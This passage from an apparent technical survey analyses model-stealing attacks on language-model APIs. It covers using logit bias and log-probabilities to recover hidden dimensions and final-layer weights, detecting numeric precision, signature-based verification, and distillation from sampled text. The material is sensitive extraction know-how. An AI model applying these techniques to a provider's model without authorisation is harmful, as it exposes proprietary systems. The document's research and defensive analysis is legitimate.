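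The law applies to repeated draws from one distribution, so an attacker can avoid much of the diminishing return by changing the prompt. If 100 yes-or-no prompts had unrelated probabilities, one draw from each would provide 28 bits in total, about ten times as much as 100 draws from a single prompt. But the attacker would learn only about a quarter of a bit about each probability.

A whole vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 99,999 free parameters, and the formula fails for any realistic number of draws. For 1,000 draws it gives about 500,000 bits, although 1,000 tokens can carry at most 16,600. Hosseini (2014), in *On redundancy of memoryless sources over countable alphabets*, warns that results for a fixed alphabet and a growing number of samples don't apply when the alphabet and the sample are of similar size. *Generalized Independent Components Analysis Over Finite Alphabets* (2018) gives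 a refined version for the worst case and large n, which replaces log n with log(n/m), where m is the number of symbols in the alphabet. With 10 million draws from a vocabulary of 100,000, this version gives about 332,000 bits, or 0.03 bits per draw.

### When a rough estimate is enough

Some attacks need only a rough idea of which probabilities are higher than others. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test for whether a suspect model descends from a known open model. Language models memorize text from late in their training slightly better than earlier text. If the suspect model assigns higher probabilities to passages from later in the open model's training, it probably comes from the same training run. The test uses only the ranking of the probabilities, so it can tolerate large errors in their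 values.

To simulate an API that returns only text, Kuditipudi and colleagues took 3 million samples from the training data of OLMo-7B, an open model. They prompted the model with 16-token prefixes, drew the next token up to 16 times after each, and counted how often it matched the real continuation. They then compared how these estimates and the true log-probabilities ranked the samples. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. The p-value in the table is the chance of a link with the training order at least this strong if the model were unrelated.

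| Samples per prefix | Rank correlation with the true log-probabilities | p-value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 | 0.85 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 16 | 0.92 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁶ |

With one sample, each estimate can only be 0 or 1, but the test still gave a clear result because it used many prefixes. Going from 4 samples to 16 took 36 million more draws and improved the ranking but not the p-value. An attacker who wanted the probability of one particular token would have learned very little from even 16 samples.

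### Turning a logit bias into a measurement

With a logit bias, a caller can measure individual logits at far lower cost than by counting. At temperature 0, the server returns the token with the largest sum of logit and bias. If that is token k, the caller knows that

z_k + b_k ≥ z_j + b_j for every other token j

and therefore that z_k − z_j is at least b_j − b_k. The caller chose the biases, so each reply places a limit on the difference between hidden logits, even though it contains no numbers.

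*Language Model Inversion*, by Morris, Zhao and colleagues, uses binary search to find the difference between two tokens' logits. The caller raises the bias on one token until it overtakes the most likely token, then repeatedly halves the interval containing the bias at which the output changes. In the book prompt, "table" has a logit of 1.386 and "floor" has 0. The server returns "table" with a bias of 1 on "floor" and returns "floor" with a bias of 2, so the difference is between 1 and 2. Trying 1.5, 1.25 and 1.375 narrows it to between 1.375 and 1.5.

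Narrowing a range of width B to a width of ε takes log₂(B/ε) calls. For a range of 100 and a width of 0.1, that is 10 calls. An error of 0.1 in a natural logarithm is an error of about 10% in the probability. Estimating a probability of 0.01 that accurately by counting took 9,900 draws. Rare tokens take no more calls than common ones, as long as the permitted bias is large enough to bring them to the top. Carlini and colleagues found that a bias of up to 100 was enough for every token on most of the models and prompts they used.

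The search measures a token's logit relative to the most likely token's, so the caller also needs the top token's probability to turn the result into a probability. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes this conversion for an API that reports the top token's log-probability. The caller subtracts the bias at the tipping point from that number. For "floor", this gives −0.693 − 1.386 = −2.079, the correct value. If the API hides the top token's log-probability as well, the caller can estimate it by counting how often the token appears in sampled outputs, which takes few samples for a likely token. The caller could also measure every token in the vocabulary and use the fact that the probabilities add up to 1.

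A logit bias helps even if the API doesn't allow temperature 0. Adding b to a token's logit multiplies its odds, p/(1 − p), by e^b, so a bias of 4.6 raises a token's probability from 0.01 to about 0.5. About 400 draws then give the biased odds to within 10%, and the caller divides by e^4.6 to recover the original odds. Without the bias, the same accuracy takes 9,900 draws.

Recovering the whole distribution one token at a time still takes many API calls. Morris and colleagues give the number as the vocabulary size times the bits of precision. Finlayson and colleagues estimate 800,000 calls for 100,000 tokens, a range of 100 and a precision of one millionth. Their figure corresponds to a base-10 logarithm, but halving an interval requires base 2, which gives about 2.7 million calls.

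### Measuring many tokens at once

Each reply in a one-token search is either the top token or the biased one, so it carries at most 1 bit. Carlini and colleagues get more information from each query by biasing many tokens at once. At the time, OpenAI's API accepted biases on up to 300 tokens, which allowed about 300 different replies.

Their attack keeps an interval for each token that must contain the token's logit. In the first version, the attacker sets the biases so that all the tokens would tie if every logit were at the midpoint of its interval. The token the server returns is the one furthest above its midpoint, which gives an inequality for every other token in the query. The attacker uses the inequalities from all the queries so far to narrow the intervals, then chooses new biases.

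This version wastes some of its queries. A token with a wide interval is more likely to be far above its midpoint, so the API keeps returning the same few tokens. The attacker learns little from such predictable replies and would learn the most if every possible reply were equally likely.

The improved version comes close to this by giving the other tokens smaller biases, so that each overtakes the current top token only if its logit is in roughly the top 2% of its interval. With 300 such tokens, the API should return the top token only about once in 301 queries, and the remaining results are spread more evenly among the other tokens. The change reduced the number of queries per logit from 5.4 to 3.7 and gave more precise results.

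### The minimum number of queries

No text-only attack can improve on this indefinitely, because a reply that consists of one token can carry only so much information. Carlini and colleagues make this precise in a result they number Lemma G.1. Suppose the V logits are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of width B. To recover all of them to a precision of ε, an attacker needs at least

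V log₂(B/ε) / log₂ V

queries.

To prove this, we divide the range into B/ε steps of width ε. Identifying the right step for one logit takes log₂(B/ε) bits, because all the steps are equally likely. The logits are independent, so identifying the steps for all V of them takes V log₂(B/ε) bits.

Each reply is one of V tokens, so it gives the attacker at most log₂ V new bits, whatever the prompt and the biases. So q replies give at most q log₂ V bits, even if the attacker uses earlier replies to choose later queries. This total must be at least V log₂(B/ε), so q must be at least V log₂(B/ε) / log₂ V.

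If the API lets the caller bias only 300 tokens, there are only about 300 possible replies, because a token without a bias can never overtake the top token. The maximum information per query falls from 16.6 bits to log₂ 300, or 8.2 bits, which doubles the minimum number of queries. For logits with a range of 100 and a precision of 18 binary digits after the point, the minimum is (6.6 + 18)/8.2, or 3.0 queries per logit, so the attack that took 3.7 was close to the minimum.

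The assumption of independent logits fails for an attacker who has already mapped the subspace that Finlayson and colleagues describe. With h = 4,096 and V = 100,000, that attacker has to measure only one logit in 24, and the minimum falls in proportion. But mapping the subspace takes h full vectors, which the attacker has to recover without this shortcut.

### The 2024 attacks in bits per query

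Carlini and colleagues tested six ways to recover logits, three with log-probabilities and three without. The table gives their results, with an added column for the bits of precision divided by the queries per logit.

| Attack | Log-probabilities in the reply | Bits of precision | Queries per logit | Bits per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four logits per query, with a reference token | top 5 | 23.0 | 0.25 | 92 |
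| Five logits per query, without a reference token | top 5 | 11.5 | 0.64 | 18 |
| Small change in the top token | top 1 | 6.1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Search on one token at a time | none | 7.2 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Many tokens, biases set to midpoints | none | 15.7 | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| Many tokens, replies about equally likely | none | 18.0 | 3.7 | 4.9 |

The best attack used a bias to push four chosen tokens into the top five, alongside the token that was already most likely. The biases change the sum that the softmax divides by, but this shifts all five log-probabilities by the same amount, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts one from another. Suppose an API returns the top two tokens, and the caller adds 10 to the logit of "floor" in the book prompt. The reported log-probability of "floor" is then 8.614 above that of "table". Subtracting 10 gives −1.386, the original difference.

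The second attack needed more queries than the first and gave half the precision, although in theory it should have been more efficient because it does not use one of the five reported probabilities for a reference token. With large biases, the five probabilities add up to almost exactly 1, and the calculation depends on the tiny remainder, which can easily be smaller than the rounding errors.

The third attack uses only the top token's log-probability. The caller lowers another token's logit by 1 and measures how much the top token's log-probability changes. Lowering "floor" raises "table" from 50% to 54.3%, from which the caller can calculate that "floor" had a probability of 12.5%. Lowering a one-in-a-million token would change the top token's log-probability by only about 0.0000006, so this attack is much less precise.

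The best attack with log-probabilities extracted 92 bits per query, about 19 times as much as the best attack without them and more than five times the 16.6 bits that any single token could carry. A longer reply could widen the gap. Carlini and colleagues show how to make the model repeat one token while four others stay in the top five, so the attacker can read four logits at every position of a single reply.

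The text attack recovers 4.9 bits per query against a ceiling of 8.2, but the ceiling also counts the bits needed to locate each logit within its initial range. If that range is 100 wide, this adds 6.6 bits per logit and raises the attack's rate to 6.7 bits per query. That figure is probably too high. Ten replies in a one-token search can narrow a range of 100 only to about 0.1, or 3.4 bits of precision, yet the table gives 7.2. Either the search started from a narrower range, or the table reports an average precision, which is better than the lemma's worst-case error implies. The text attack's true rate is probably between 4.9 and 6.7 bits per query, and log-probabilities have a large advantage in either case.

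The third attack obtained 6.1 bits per query from a single log-probability, only slightly more than the best text-only attack. So how much log-probabilities help depends on how many the API returns and what else the caller can change.

These results describe APIs before 2024. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attacks. OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it reports, which blocks the first three attacks. That change alone doesn't block the text-only attacks, because they don't use log-probabilities.

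### What hiding the numbers buys

Hiding log-probabilities makes them harder to learn, but how much harder depends on the controls the caller still has. The table shows roughly how much effort it takes to find one token's probability to within about 10% when the most likely token has a probability of 0.5.

| What the caller has | Token with p = 0.01 | Token with p = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Full log-probabilities | 1 reply | 1 reply |
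| Text, logit bias and temperature 0 | 10 replies, plus 100 draws for the top token | the same |
| Text and logit bias at temperature 1 | 400 draws, plus a few to find a suitable bias | the same |
| Text only | 9,900 draws | 100 million draws |

If a provider hides log-probabilities but keeps logit bias, recovering a single token's probability takes tens or hundreds of times as many queries. Recovering a full vector of 100,000 logits with the best attacks in 2024 would have taken about 370,000 queries without log-probabilities and 25,000 with them, a factor of 15. If the provider also removes logit bias, the rare tokens that make up most of the vector become almost impossible to measure.

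Other settings can also reveal probabilities. Carlini and colleagues suggest that unrestricted control over temperature or top-k sampling, which limits the draw to the k most likely tokens, could leak logits through repeated queries. The top_p setting shows how this could work. In the book prompt, "table" has a probability of 0.5, so the server would always return "table" with top_p just below 0.5. Just above 0.5, "shelf" becomes eligible and appears in a third of the draws. Twenty draws would almost certainly show whether "shelf" is eligible, and ten rounds of halving would find the threshold to within 0.001. This takes 200 draws, while counting tokens at the normal setting would take 250,000 for the same precision. The method works only for the most likely tokens, because a rare token would hardly ever appear even when it was eligible.

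How much protection an API gets from hiding log-probabilities depends as much on the attacker's aim as on the API's settings. In the test on OLMo-7B, one sampled token per prefix gave a clear result, so hiding the log-probabilities would have given little protection. But sampled text without a logit bias would be close to useless to an attacker who wants thousands of precise logits, for example to work out a model's hidden dimension.

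## What log-probabilities reveal about weights and design

A caller who has a few thousand full vectors of log-probabilities, either directly from the API or reconstructed with a logit bias, can use ordinary linear algebra to work out the model's hidden dimension and nearly all of its final matrix W. This works because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can't produce 100,000 independent numbers.

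### The softmax bottleneck

The last step of the network multiplies the hidden vector by W. If the hidden vector has entries x₁ to x_h, and the columns of W are w₁ to w_h, then the vector of logits is

z = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + x_h w_h

The columns are fixed, so a prompt can change only the h multipliers. Every logit vector the model can produce therefore lies in the same h-dimensional subspace of a V-dimensional space. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

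Finlayson and colleagues give the example of a model with three tokens and a hidden dimension of 1. Suppose its output matrix W has the entries 3, 2 and −2 for "table", "shelf" and "floor". The hidden vector is a single number x, so the logits are 3x, 2x and −2x. They always fall on one line through the origin, rather than anywhere in three-dimensional space. Anyone who knows W and learns that "table" has a logit of 1.5 can work out that "shelf" has 1 and "floor" has −1.

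In this model, "shelf" can never be the single most likely token, because "table" is most likely when x is positive and "floor" is most likely when x is negative. Finlayson and colleagues point out that real models may also have such tokens, and that a caller who has mapped the subspace can find them without seeing W. But a model with two or more hidden dimensions need not have any. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) notes that, in theory, the bottleneck does not affect greedy decoding, so a caller who sees only the top token may be unable to detect it.

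APIs return log-probabilities, which differ from the logits by a constant that is the same for every token but varies by prompt. At x = 1, the three log-probabilities are −0.318, −1.318 and −5.318. At x = −1, they are −5.025, −4.025 and −0.025. These two points are not on one line through the origin because the constant shifts all three numbers equally, which adds a second direction. The log-probabilities therefore spread over a plane. In general, they can span h + 1 dimensions, so a caller who forgot the constant could overestimate h by one.

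Subtracting each vector's average from all its entries fixes this. The first vector becomes (2, 1, −3) and the second becomes (−2, −1, 3), which are on one line again. The caller has recovered the direction (2, 1, −3) instead of the true column (3, 2, −2), but the difference doesn't affect the model's behaviour, because adding the same number to every logit never changes a probability.

### Counting the dimensions

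To find h, an attacker collects centred vectors for n different prompts and makes them the columns of a matrix Q. Each column is W times a hidden vector, so

Q = W · H

where H has h rows and n columns. The rank of a matrix is the number of its columns that are not combinations of the others. The rank of Q can't exceed h, and Carlini and colleagues prove that it equals h if both W and H have rank h. The attacker therefore keeps adding prompts until new vectors turn out to be combinations of the old ones.

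Because of rounding errors, no vector is ever an exact combination of others. The attacker gets around this with singular value decomposition, which describes a matrix by a set of perpendicular directions. Each direction has a singular value, which measures how far the data extend that way. Beyond the first h directions there is only rounding error, so the singular values drop sharply. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) built a toy model with h = 64, and its singular values fell by fourteen orders of magnitude after the 64th. Khilar then added random noise to the logits. Even when the noise was about as large as the logits, the 64th value was still 2.6 times the 65th, and counting the values before the drop still gave the correct h.

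The attacker can find h from only some of the V entries of each vector. Barring a coincidence, any subset with more than h tokens has the same rank as the full set, so 5,000 tokens per prompt would be enough for a model with h = 4,096. Finding h therefore takes far fewer entries than finding W.

Carlini and colleagues tested the method on six open models with hidden dimensions from 768 to 8,192. For five of them, its estimate was within one of the true dimension. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it found 757 instead of 768. At the model's normal precision, the hidden vectors span only 757 dimensions. The other 11 appear in 64-bit arithmetic, with much smaller singular values. The method therefore counts the dimensions a model uses, which may be slightly fewer than it was designed to have.

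### Recovering W, up to an unknown matrix

The same decomposition also gives most of W. It writes Q as a product of three matrices, UΣRᵀ, where the columns of U are the directions, Σ holds the singular values, and R describes how the prompts combine them. Keeping only the first h directions and multiplying by R gives

UΣ = Q · R = W · H · R = W · G

where G = H · R is a square matrix with h rows and h columns. The attacker can calculate UΣ, and so has W multiplied by G, but can't calculate G without knowing the hidden vectors in H. In the three-token model, G is a single number, so the attacker might recover (4, 2, −6) without knowing that the true centred column is half that.

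For a vocabulary of 100,000 and h = 4,096, W has 410 million entries and G has 17 million, so the attack leaves about 4% of the numbers undetermined.

Further queries can't determine G completely, because different weights can give identical replies. For any invertible matrix S,

(W · S⁻¹) · (S · g(prompt)) = W · g(prompt)

This matters because Carlini and colleagues show how to build a real network that computes S · g(prompt). A transformer, the kind of network behind almost all large language models, builds up its hidden vector as a running sum. Each layer takes the current sum as input and adds its output to that sum. If we multiply the weights that produce each layer's output by S, and adjust the weights that receive its input by S⁻¹, each layer does the same internal computation as before, the final sum comes out multiplied by S, and we cannot distinguish the two networks with any prompt.

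Nearly all language models normalise the hidden vector, rescaling it to a fixed length, just before the last step. The argument then works only if S preserves lengths, as a rotation does. This reduces the unknown part of W to about h²/2 numbers, or 2% of the total in the example. The proof allows weights to be any real numbers, so it doesn't rule out, in theory, recovering W exactly when weights are stored in 4 or 8 bits. But a thief who had the rest of the network in matching form could use a rotated W just as well, because the copy would behave exactly like the original.

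The singular values can also show which kind of normalisation a model uses. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the hidden vector's entries before rescaling, which removes one dimension, although a learned constant added afterwards usually restores it. RMSNorm only rescales. If the attacker subtracts the average output vector from all the others, the learned constant cancels, and the number of large singular values falls by one for LayerNorm but not for RMSNorm. Carlini and colleagues saw this drop in OpenAI's ada and babbage models.

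### Two results from early 2024

Carlini and colleagues attacked five models that OpenAI offered on 1 January 2024, with the company's permission.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
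| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden dimensions were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. To protect the weights, the researchers extracted W only for ada and babbage, which cost less than $20 in total. With the best-fitting G, the typical error in an entry of W was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. For comparison, random starting weights differed from the true weights of open models by about 0.02.

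Finlayson and colleagues discovered the same weakness independently. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the singular values of these outputs dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They concluded that the hidden dimension was probably 4,096, because developers often choose powers of two and because errors in the data could only have raised the count. About 500 corrupted outputs would explain the difference between 4,096 and the observed count.

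That conclusion is plausible but not secure. Several known models have hidden dimensions that are not powers of two, including babbage-002 with 1,536 and two of the LLaMA models with 5,120 and 6,656. The observed range also contains 4,608 (9 × 512), which would fit the data without assuming that any of it was corrupted. Finlayson and colleagues also suggested that the model had about 7 billion parameters, as most known models of the width they inferred do, but said the figure could be much higher if the model was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

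Neither attack would work the same way today because OpenAI has retired ada and babbage and changed its API. *From Models to Services*, a survey from November 2026, still relies on these two papers to explain what log-probabilities reveal about a model's internals.

Text can also reveal a model's size, though less precisely. In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) submits fragments of well-known texts and checks whether the model continues them correctly. Larger models memorise more, so the results give a conservative lower bound on the number of parameters. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) describes how to estimate the hidden dimension, number of layers and parameter count from APIs that reveal less than the 2024 attacks required.

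### The number format behind the logits

Log-probabilities can also leak the number format a provider uses to run its model, which companies rarely disclose. Lower-precision formats make a model cheaper to run but represent numbers in coarser steps. FP32 uses 32 bits and has steps of about 0.0000001 near the number 1. BF16 uses 16 bits and has steps of about 0.008 near 1. FP8 uses 8 bits and comes in two common versions, E4M3 with steps of 0.125 near 1 and E5M2 with steps of 0.25.

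*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2026) shows that 20 log-probabilities from a single call are usually enough to find the numerical format of the logits. The server turns logits into log-probabilities by subtracting a constant calculated in FP32. This hides a pattern that would be easy to spot in the logits themselves, since a BF16 logit can take only 65,536 values.

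The constant is the same for all 20 numbers, so the attacker can search for it. To test for BF16, the attacker tries each of the 65,536 possible BF16 values as the first logit. Each guess implies a value for the constant, which the attacker adds to the other 19 log-probabilities to check whether they all become BF16 numbers, allowing for tiny rounding errors. For example, the log-probabilities −1.012399, −2.371774 and −3.793649 look arbitrary, but adding 3.137399 turns them into 2.125, 0.765625 and −0.65625, which are all exact BF16 values. The attacker tests the coarsest format first and reports FP32 if nothing coarser fits. The search takes milliseconds.

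Zhang and colleagues ran it on 100 prompts for each of ten commercial models.

| Format found | Models, with the share of prompts that gave this answer |
|---|---|
| FP32 | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo (all 100%) |
| BF16 | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini (all 100%), GPT-4.1 nano (98%), GPT-4o (97%) |

The few disagreements come from wrong constants that happen to fit. The method reported FP8 for 3% of the GPT-4o prompts and FP16, another 16-bit format, for 2% of the GPT-4.1 nano prompts. Zhang and colleagues attribute these errors to very large logits, where the steps between representable values are wider in every format, so accidental matches are more likely.

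They also tested the method on a small open model whose logits they had rounded themselves, so they knew the correct format. It mistook E4M3 for E5M2 in 11% of cases. In one of these, the true logits included 1.625, 0.625 and −0.75. Adding 1.375 to the constant turned them into 3, 2 and 0.625, which E5M2 can also represent. They could not have determined the format from that reply alone, though further replies usually resolve the ambiguity.

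A result of FP32 is weaker evidence than a result of BF16, because the method reports FP32 when it finds no pattern. A server that rescaled BF16 logits in FP32 before computing the probabilities would erase the pattern. The change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could therefore reflect a change in such processing rather than in the logits' original format, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed either explanation. The result also applies only to the logits, and the weights in earlier layers may use other formats.

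A caller can't practically make the same measurement from sampled text. Rounding a logit near 1 to BF16 changes a 50% probability by at most 0.1 percentage points. Measuring the probability that precisely would take about 250,000 samples, and the caller still wouldn't know its value before rounding. But learning which of five number formats the model uses gives the caller only 2.3 bits of information at most, while 20 log-probabilities in FP32 take up 640 bits.

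### A signature in every output

A model's subspace can identify it. Finlayson and colleagues found that an output from one training checkpoint of Pythia-70M, a small open model, fitted that checkpoint's subspace but not those of the checkpoints just before and after. But anyone who has mapped the subspace can make up new vectors in it, so this signature is easy to forge.

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a signature that is much harder to fake. It comes from the normalisation step. If the hidden size h were 2, normalised hidden vectors would all lie on a circle, and the last layer's weight matrix W would stretch and turn the circle into an ellipse. With thousands of dimensions, the circle becomes a sphere and the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid. Different models have different ellipsoids, so almost no vector lies on two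 of them. To check an output, a verifier centres the log-probabilities, reverses the last layer's calculation and measures the length of the result. If the output came from the model, the length is almost exactly 1.

They tested this on outputs from four open models: Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and gpt-oss. Before each check, they moved the output into the subspace of the model they were testing, so that the subspace alone couldn't reveal the source. The true source always fitted best, by several orders of magnitude. The test even distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the last checkpoint before it.

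A verifier needs the parameters of the last layer, so the test suits a provider or an auditor whom the provider trusts. In a dispute over a harmful reply, for example, the auditor could check whether the log-probabilities came from the provider's model. However, someone could fool the test by splicing stored genuine outputs together in a new order, and any alteration to the numbers can remove the signature. With fewer than h log-probabilities, a verifier can sometimes rule a model out but can't confirm it, so 20 are far too few to confirm a match.

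An outsider would need h(h + 3)/2 full vectors from the API to work out the ellipse, but only h to find the subspace. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that collecting the vectors for the ellipse would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. For a model with h = 8,192 and prices like those of GPT-4 Turbo, it would cost over $16 million. The calculation is an even greater obstacle. With known methods, its running time grows with the sixth power of h, so doubling h multiplies the time by 64. Finlayson and colleagues recovered the ellipse of a model with h = 64, and a rough extrapolation suggests that a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years. This is a practical barrier, and nobody has proved that a much faster method is impossible.

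The same calculation would reduce the uncertainty about W from any invertible matrix to a rotation. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated that step only on a model with 14 million parameters, so in practice an attacker can recover a commercial model's W only up to an invertible matrix.

Text can identify models too, if the attacker has a list of candidates. *From Models to Services* cites LLMmap, a tool that distinguishes 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy from eight exchanges, even when the system prompt is unknown. Log-probabilities require less output, since the full vector for one token is enough, and they can separate versions whose text would be hard to tell apart.

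### Below the last layer

The 2024 attacks reached only the last layer because, as Carlini and colleagues explain, the earlier layers are not linear. Researchers have since made progress on those layers, but only by assuming access that an API doesn't give.

Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, recovered weights from blocks of Qwen, Llama and Gemma, three families of open models. A feed-forward block is the part of a transformer layer that processes the vector at each position separately. In many current models it multiplies two branches together:

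y = W_o (σ(W_g x) ⊙ W_u x)

Here x is the block's input, σ is a smooth function applied to each entry, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Shi and Fu first changed the input slightly in different directions and measured how the output curved. This revealed the line each row of W_g lies along, but not which way the row points along it. They then compared the outputs for x and −x. Half the difference doesn't depend on which way each row points, so they used it to find the other unknowns. Finally, they used half the sum to find which way the rows point.

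In high-precision arithmetic, the blocks recovered from six Qwen layers had a median output error of less than one part in 100,000. When the target ran in four ordinary number formats, the median error ranged from 0.3% to 4.6%, and no test recovered every stored weight exactly. But Shi and Fu fed vectors of their choice directly into an isolated block and saw its raw output. An API customer can send only tokens, and later layers transform the block's output before the customer sees it. Shi and Fu write that obtaining the block's responses from the model's final outputs "remains unsolved".

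Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, make a similar assumption. They used 8,193 queries to recover the weight directions of a simpler block in small image classifiers, with an average alignment of 0.92 or 0.94 depending on the type of block, where 1 is perfect. After they fitted the remaining weights and put the copied block into the classifier, the classifier gave the same answer as the original more than 92% of the time. The number of queries grows with the square of the block's input dimension, so the same measurement on a block with 4,096 inputs would take about 34 million queries. Hasan and Vassilev suggest that an attacker might get such access where a company splits a model across machines and lets one part run independently, which would be a different leak from log-probabilities in an API reply.

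Attacks that recover whole ReLU networks from their final outputs still rely on high-precision arithmetic, typically 64-bit, as *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes.

Khilar argues that some details of a model's weights and design cannot be recovered by any technique, however many log-probabilities are collected, because they do not affect the outputs. In one toy model, the inputs to a layer varied in only 8 of 64 dimensions, so 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in the layer's first matrix could not be determined from the outputs. Khilar could also change the layer's width without changing any reply, by adding two neurons that cancelled each other out.

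This is a good reason not to expect an exact copy of the weights, but it doesn't rule out a copy that behaves identically, because a thief doesn't need weights that never affect an output. The 87.5% figure depends on the toy model's narrow inputs, and less would be hidden in a real layer whose inputs vary in more dimensions. Khilar leaves the case of realistic models open. For now, the main obstacle to stealing deeper layers through an API is that nobody knows how to separate one layer's effect from the effects of all the others.

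A caller can also try to learn the model's behaviour instead of its weights. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) finds structure like the softmax bottleneck across whole sequences of tokens. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) proves that a caller with access to logits could use such structure to learn a model's output distribution efficiently.

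### Why so many bits can amount to so little

A matrix W with 100,000 rows and 4,096 columns holds billions of bits but makes up only about 6% of a model with 7 billion parameters. For LLaMA 7B, which has a smaller vocabulary, the share is about 2%. The share is usually even smaller in larger models, because the other layers grow faster than W.

The stolen matrix W can't generate text on its own. It converts a hidden vector into token scores, but the rest of the network has to compute that vector from the prompt, using what it has learned about grammar, facts and reasoning. An attacker who has W still has to query the API for each new prompt. The log-probabilities in the reply let the attacker recover the hidden vector, up to the unknown matrix G, but only for that prompt.

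The hidden dimension h contains far less information. An attacker who considered every multiple of 128 up to 16,384 equally likely would gain only 7 bits by finding h. For a model with h = 4,096, finding it might take 4,200 vectors of 5,000 log-probabilities each, or 336 million bits at 16 bits per number. Almost all of those bits describe W and the hidden vectors for the chosen prompts, which are useless to an attacker who only wants h.

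A competitor might still value the width as a clue to a model's size and running costs, though the estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo shows how uncertain that inference is. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences from the theft of the last layer. They suggested that it might strengthen other attacks, but didn't test this. Finlayson and colleagues thought the benefits outweighed the harm, because customers could use the same methods to check which model a provider was running. Carlini's group had reasons to present its discovery as a security warning, and Finlayson's had reasons to present its own as a tool for accountability, but both agree that the direct damage is small. A company that wants to protect its investment in a model is in greater danger from a competitor who copies what the model does, which requires neither W nor h.

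## Copying a model's behaviour from text or from probabilities

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A company can distil its own large model into a smaller one that costs less to run, and a competitor can do the same with a model it reaches only through an API. The student can learn from text sampled from the teacher or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible next tokens.

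### Why text is enough in the limit

Write p for the teacher's probabilities after some prompt, q for the student's, and sⱼ for the student's logit for token j. The usual training loss is the cross-entropy,

L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

which is smallest when q equals p. Because log qᵢ = sᵢ − log Σₖ exp(sₖ), and the teacher's probabilities add up to 1, this is the same as

L = log Σₖ exp(sₖ) − Σᵢ pᵢ sᵢ

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as each logit rises, and for token j it equals qⱼ − pⱼ. Training moves the logits in the direction opposite to the gradient.

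If the API returns only a sampled token, the student trains as though the teacher had put all its probability on that token. The gradient for token j is then qⱼ − 1 if j was sampled and qⱼ otherwise. Since token j is sampled with probability pⱼ, the gradient averages qⱼ − pⱼ over many draws, the same as when the API returns the full probabilities.

Suppose the teacher gives "table" 0.7, "shelf" 0.2 and "floor" 0.1, while the student currently gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

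| Training target | Gradient for "table" | "shelf" | "floor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sampled "table" (70% of draws) | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Sampled "shelf" (20%) | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| Sampled "floor" (10%) | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.8 |
| Average over draws | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A negative number means that training raises the logit. When the teacher produces "floor", training makes the student more likely to produce it too, although the student already gives that token too much probability. The other 90% of draws, where the teacher produces a different token, correct this.

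The true gradient has a length of 0.24, and a one-draw gradient typically misses it by √(1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²), or 0.68. Averaging eight draws reduces the noise to about the size of the true gradient, and reducing it to a tenth of that size takes about 770 draws. These draws can come from different prompts, though. The gradient on the student's weights is a linear function of the gradient on its logits, and training averages it over thousands or millions of positions, which cancels much of the noise.

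Training on sampled tokens remains noisy even when the student matches the teacher exactly. Once q equals p, the full probabilities give a gradient of zero, but each sampled token still shifts the logits as much as before. Developers usually reduce the step size towards the end of training, which limits the effect of this noise.

All this assumes the server samples from p itself. At temperature 0.5, this teacher would produce "table" 91% of the time. A caller who knows the temperature can correct for it by dividing the student's logits by the temperature during training. This correction is impossible at temperature 0.

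### Why top-k probabilities are a biased target

Top-k log-probabilities have no sampling noise, but they leave out the rest of the vocabulary. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, work out what this does to a student. If a is the sum of the k probabilities that the caller has, the gradient becomes

a·qⱼ − pⱼ for the top k tokens, and a·qⱼ for all the others

For the others it is always positive, so training keeps lowering their logits. With k = 2 in the example, a is 0.9, and the student settles at 0.778 for "table", 0.222 for "shelf" and 0 for "floor". More data doesn't help, because every position has the same kind of error. Text that the server samples with top_p at 0.85 leads to the same error, because the server would keep only "table" and "shelf" and draw them, on average, 77.8% and 22.2% of the time.

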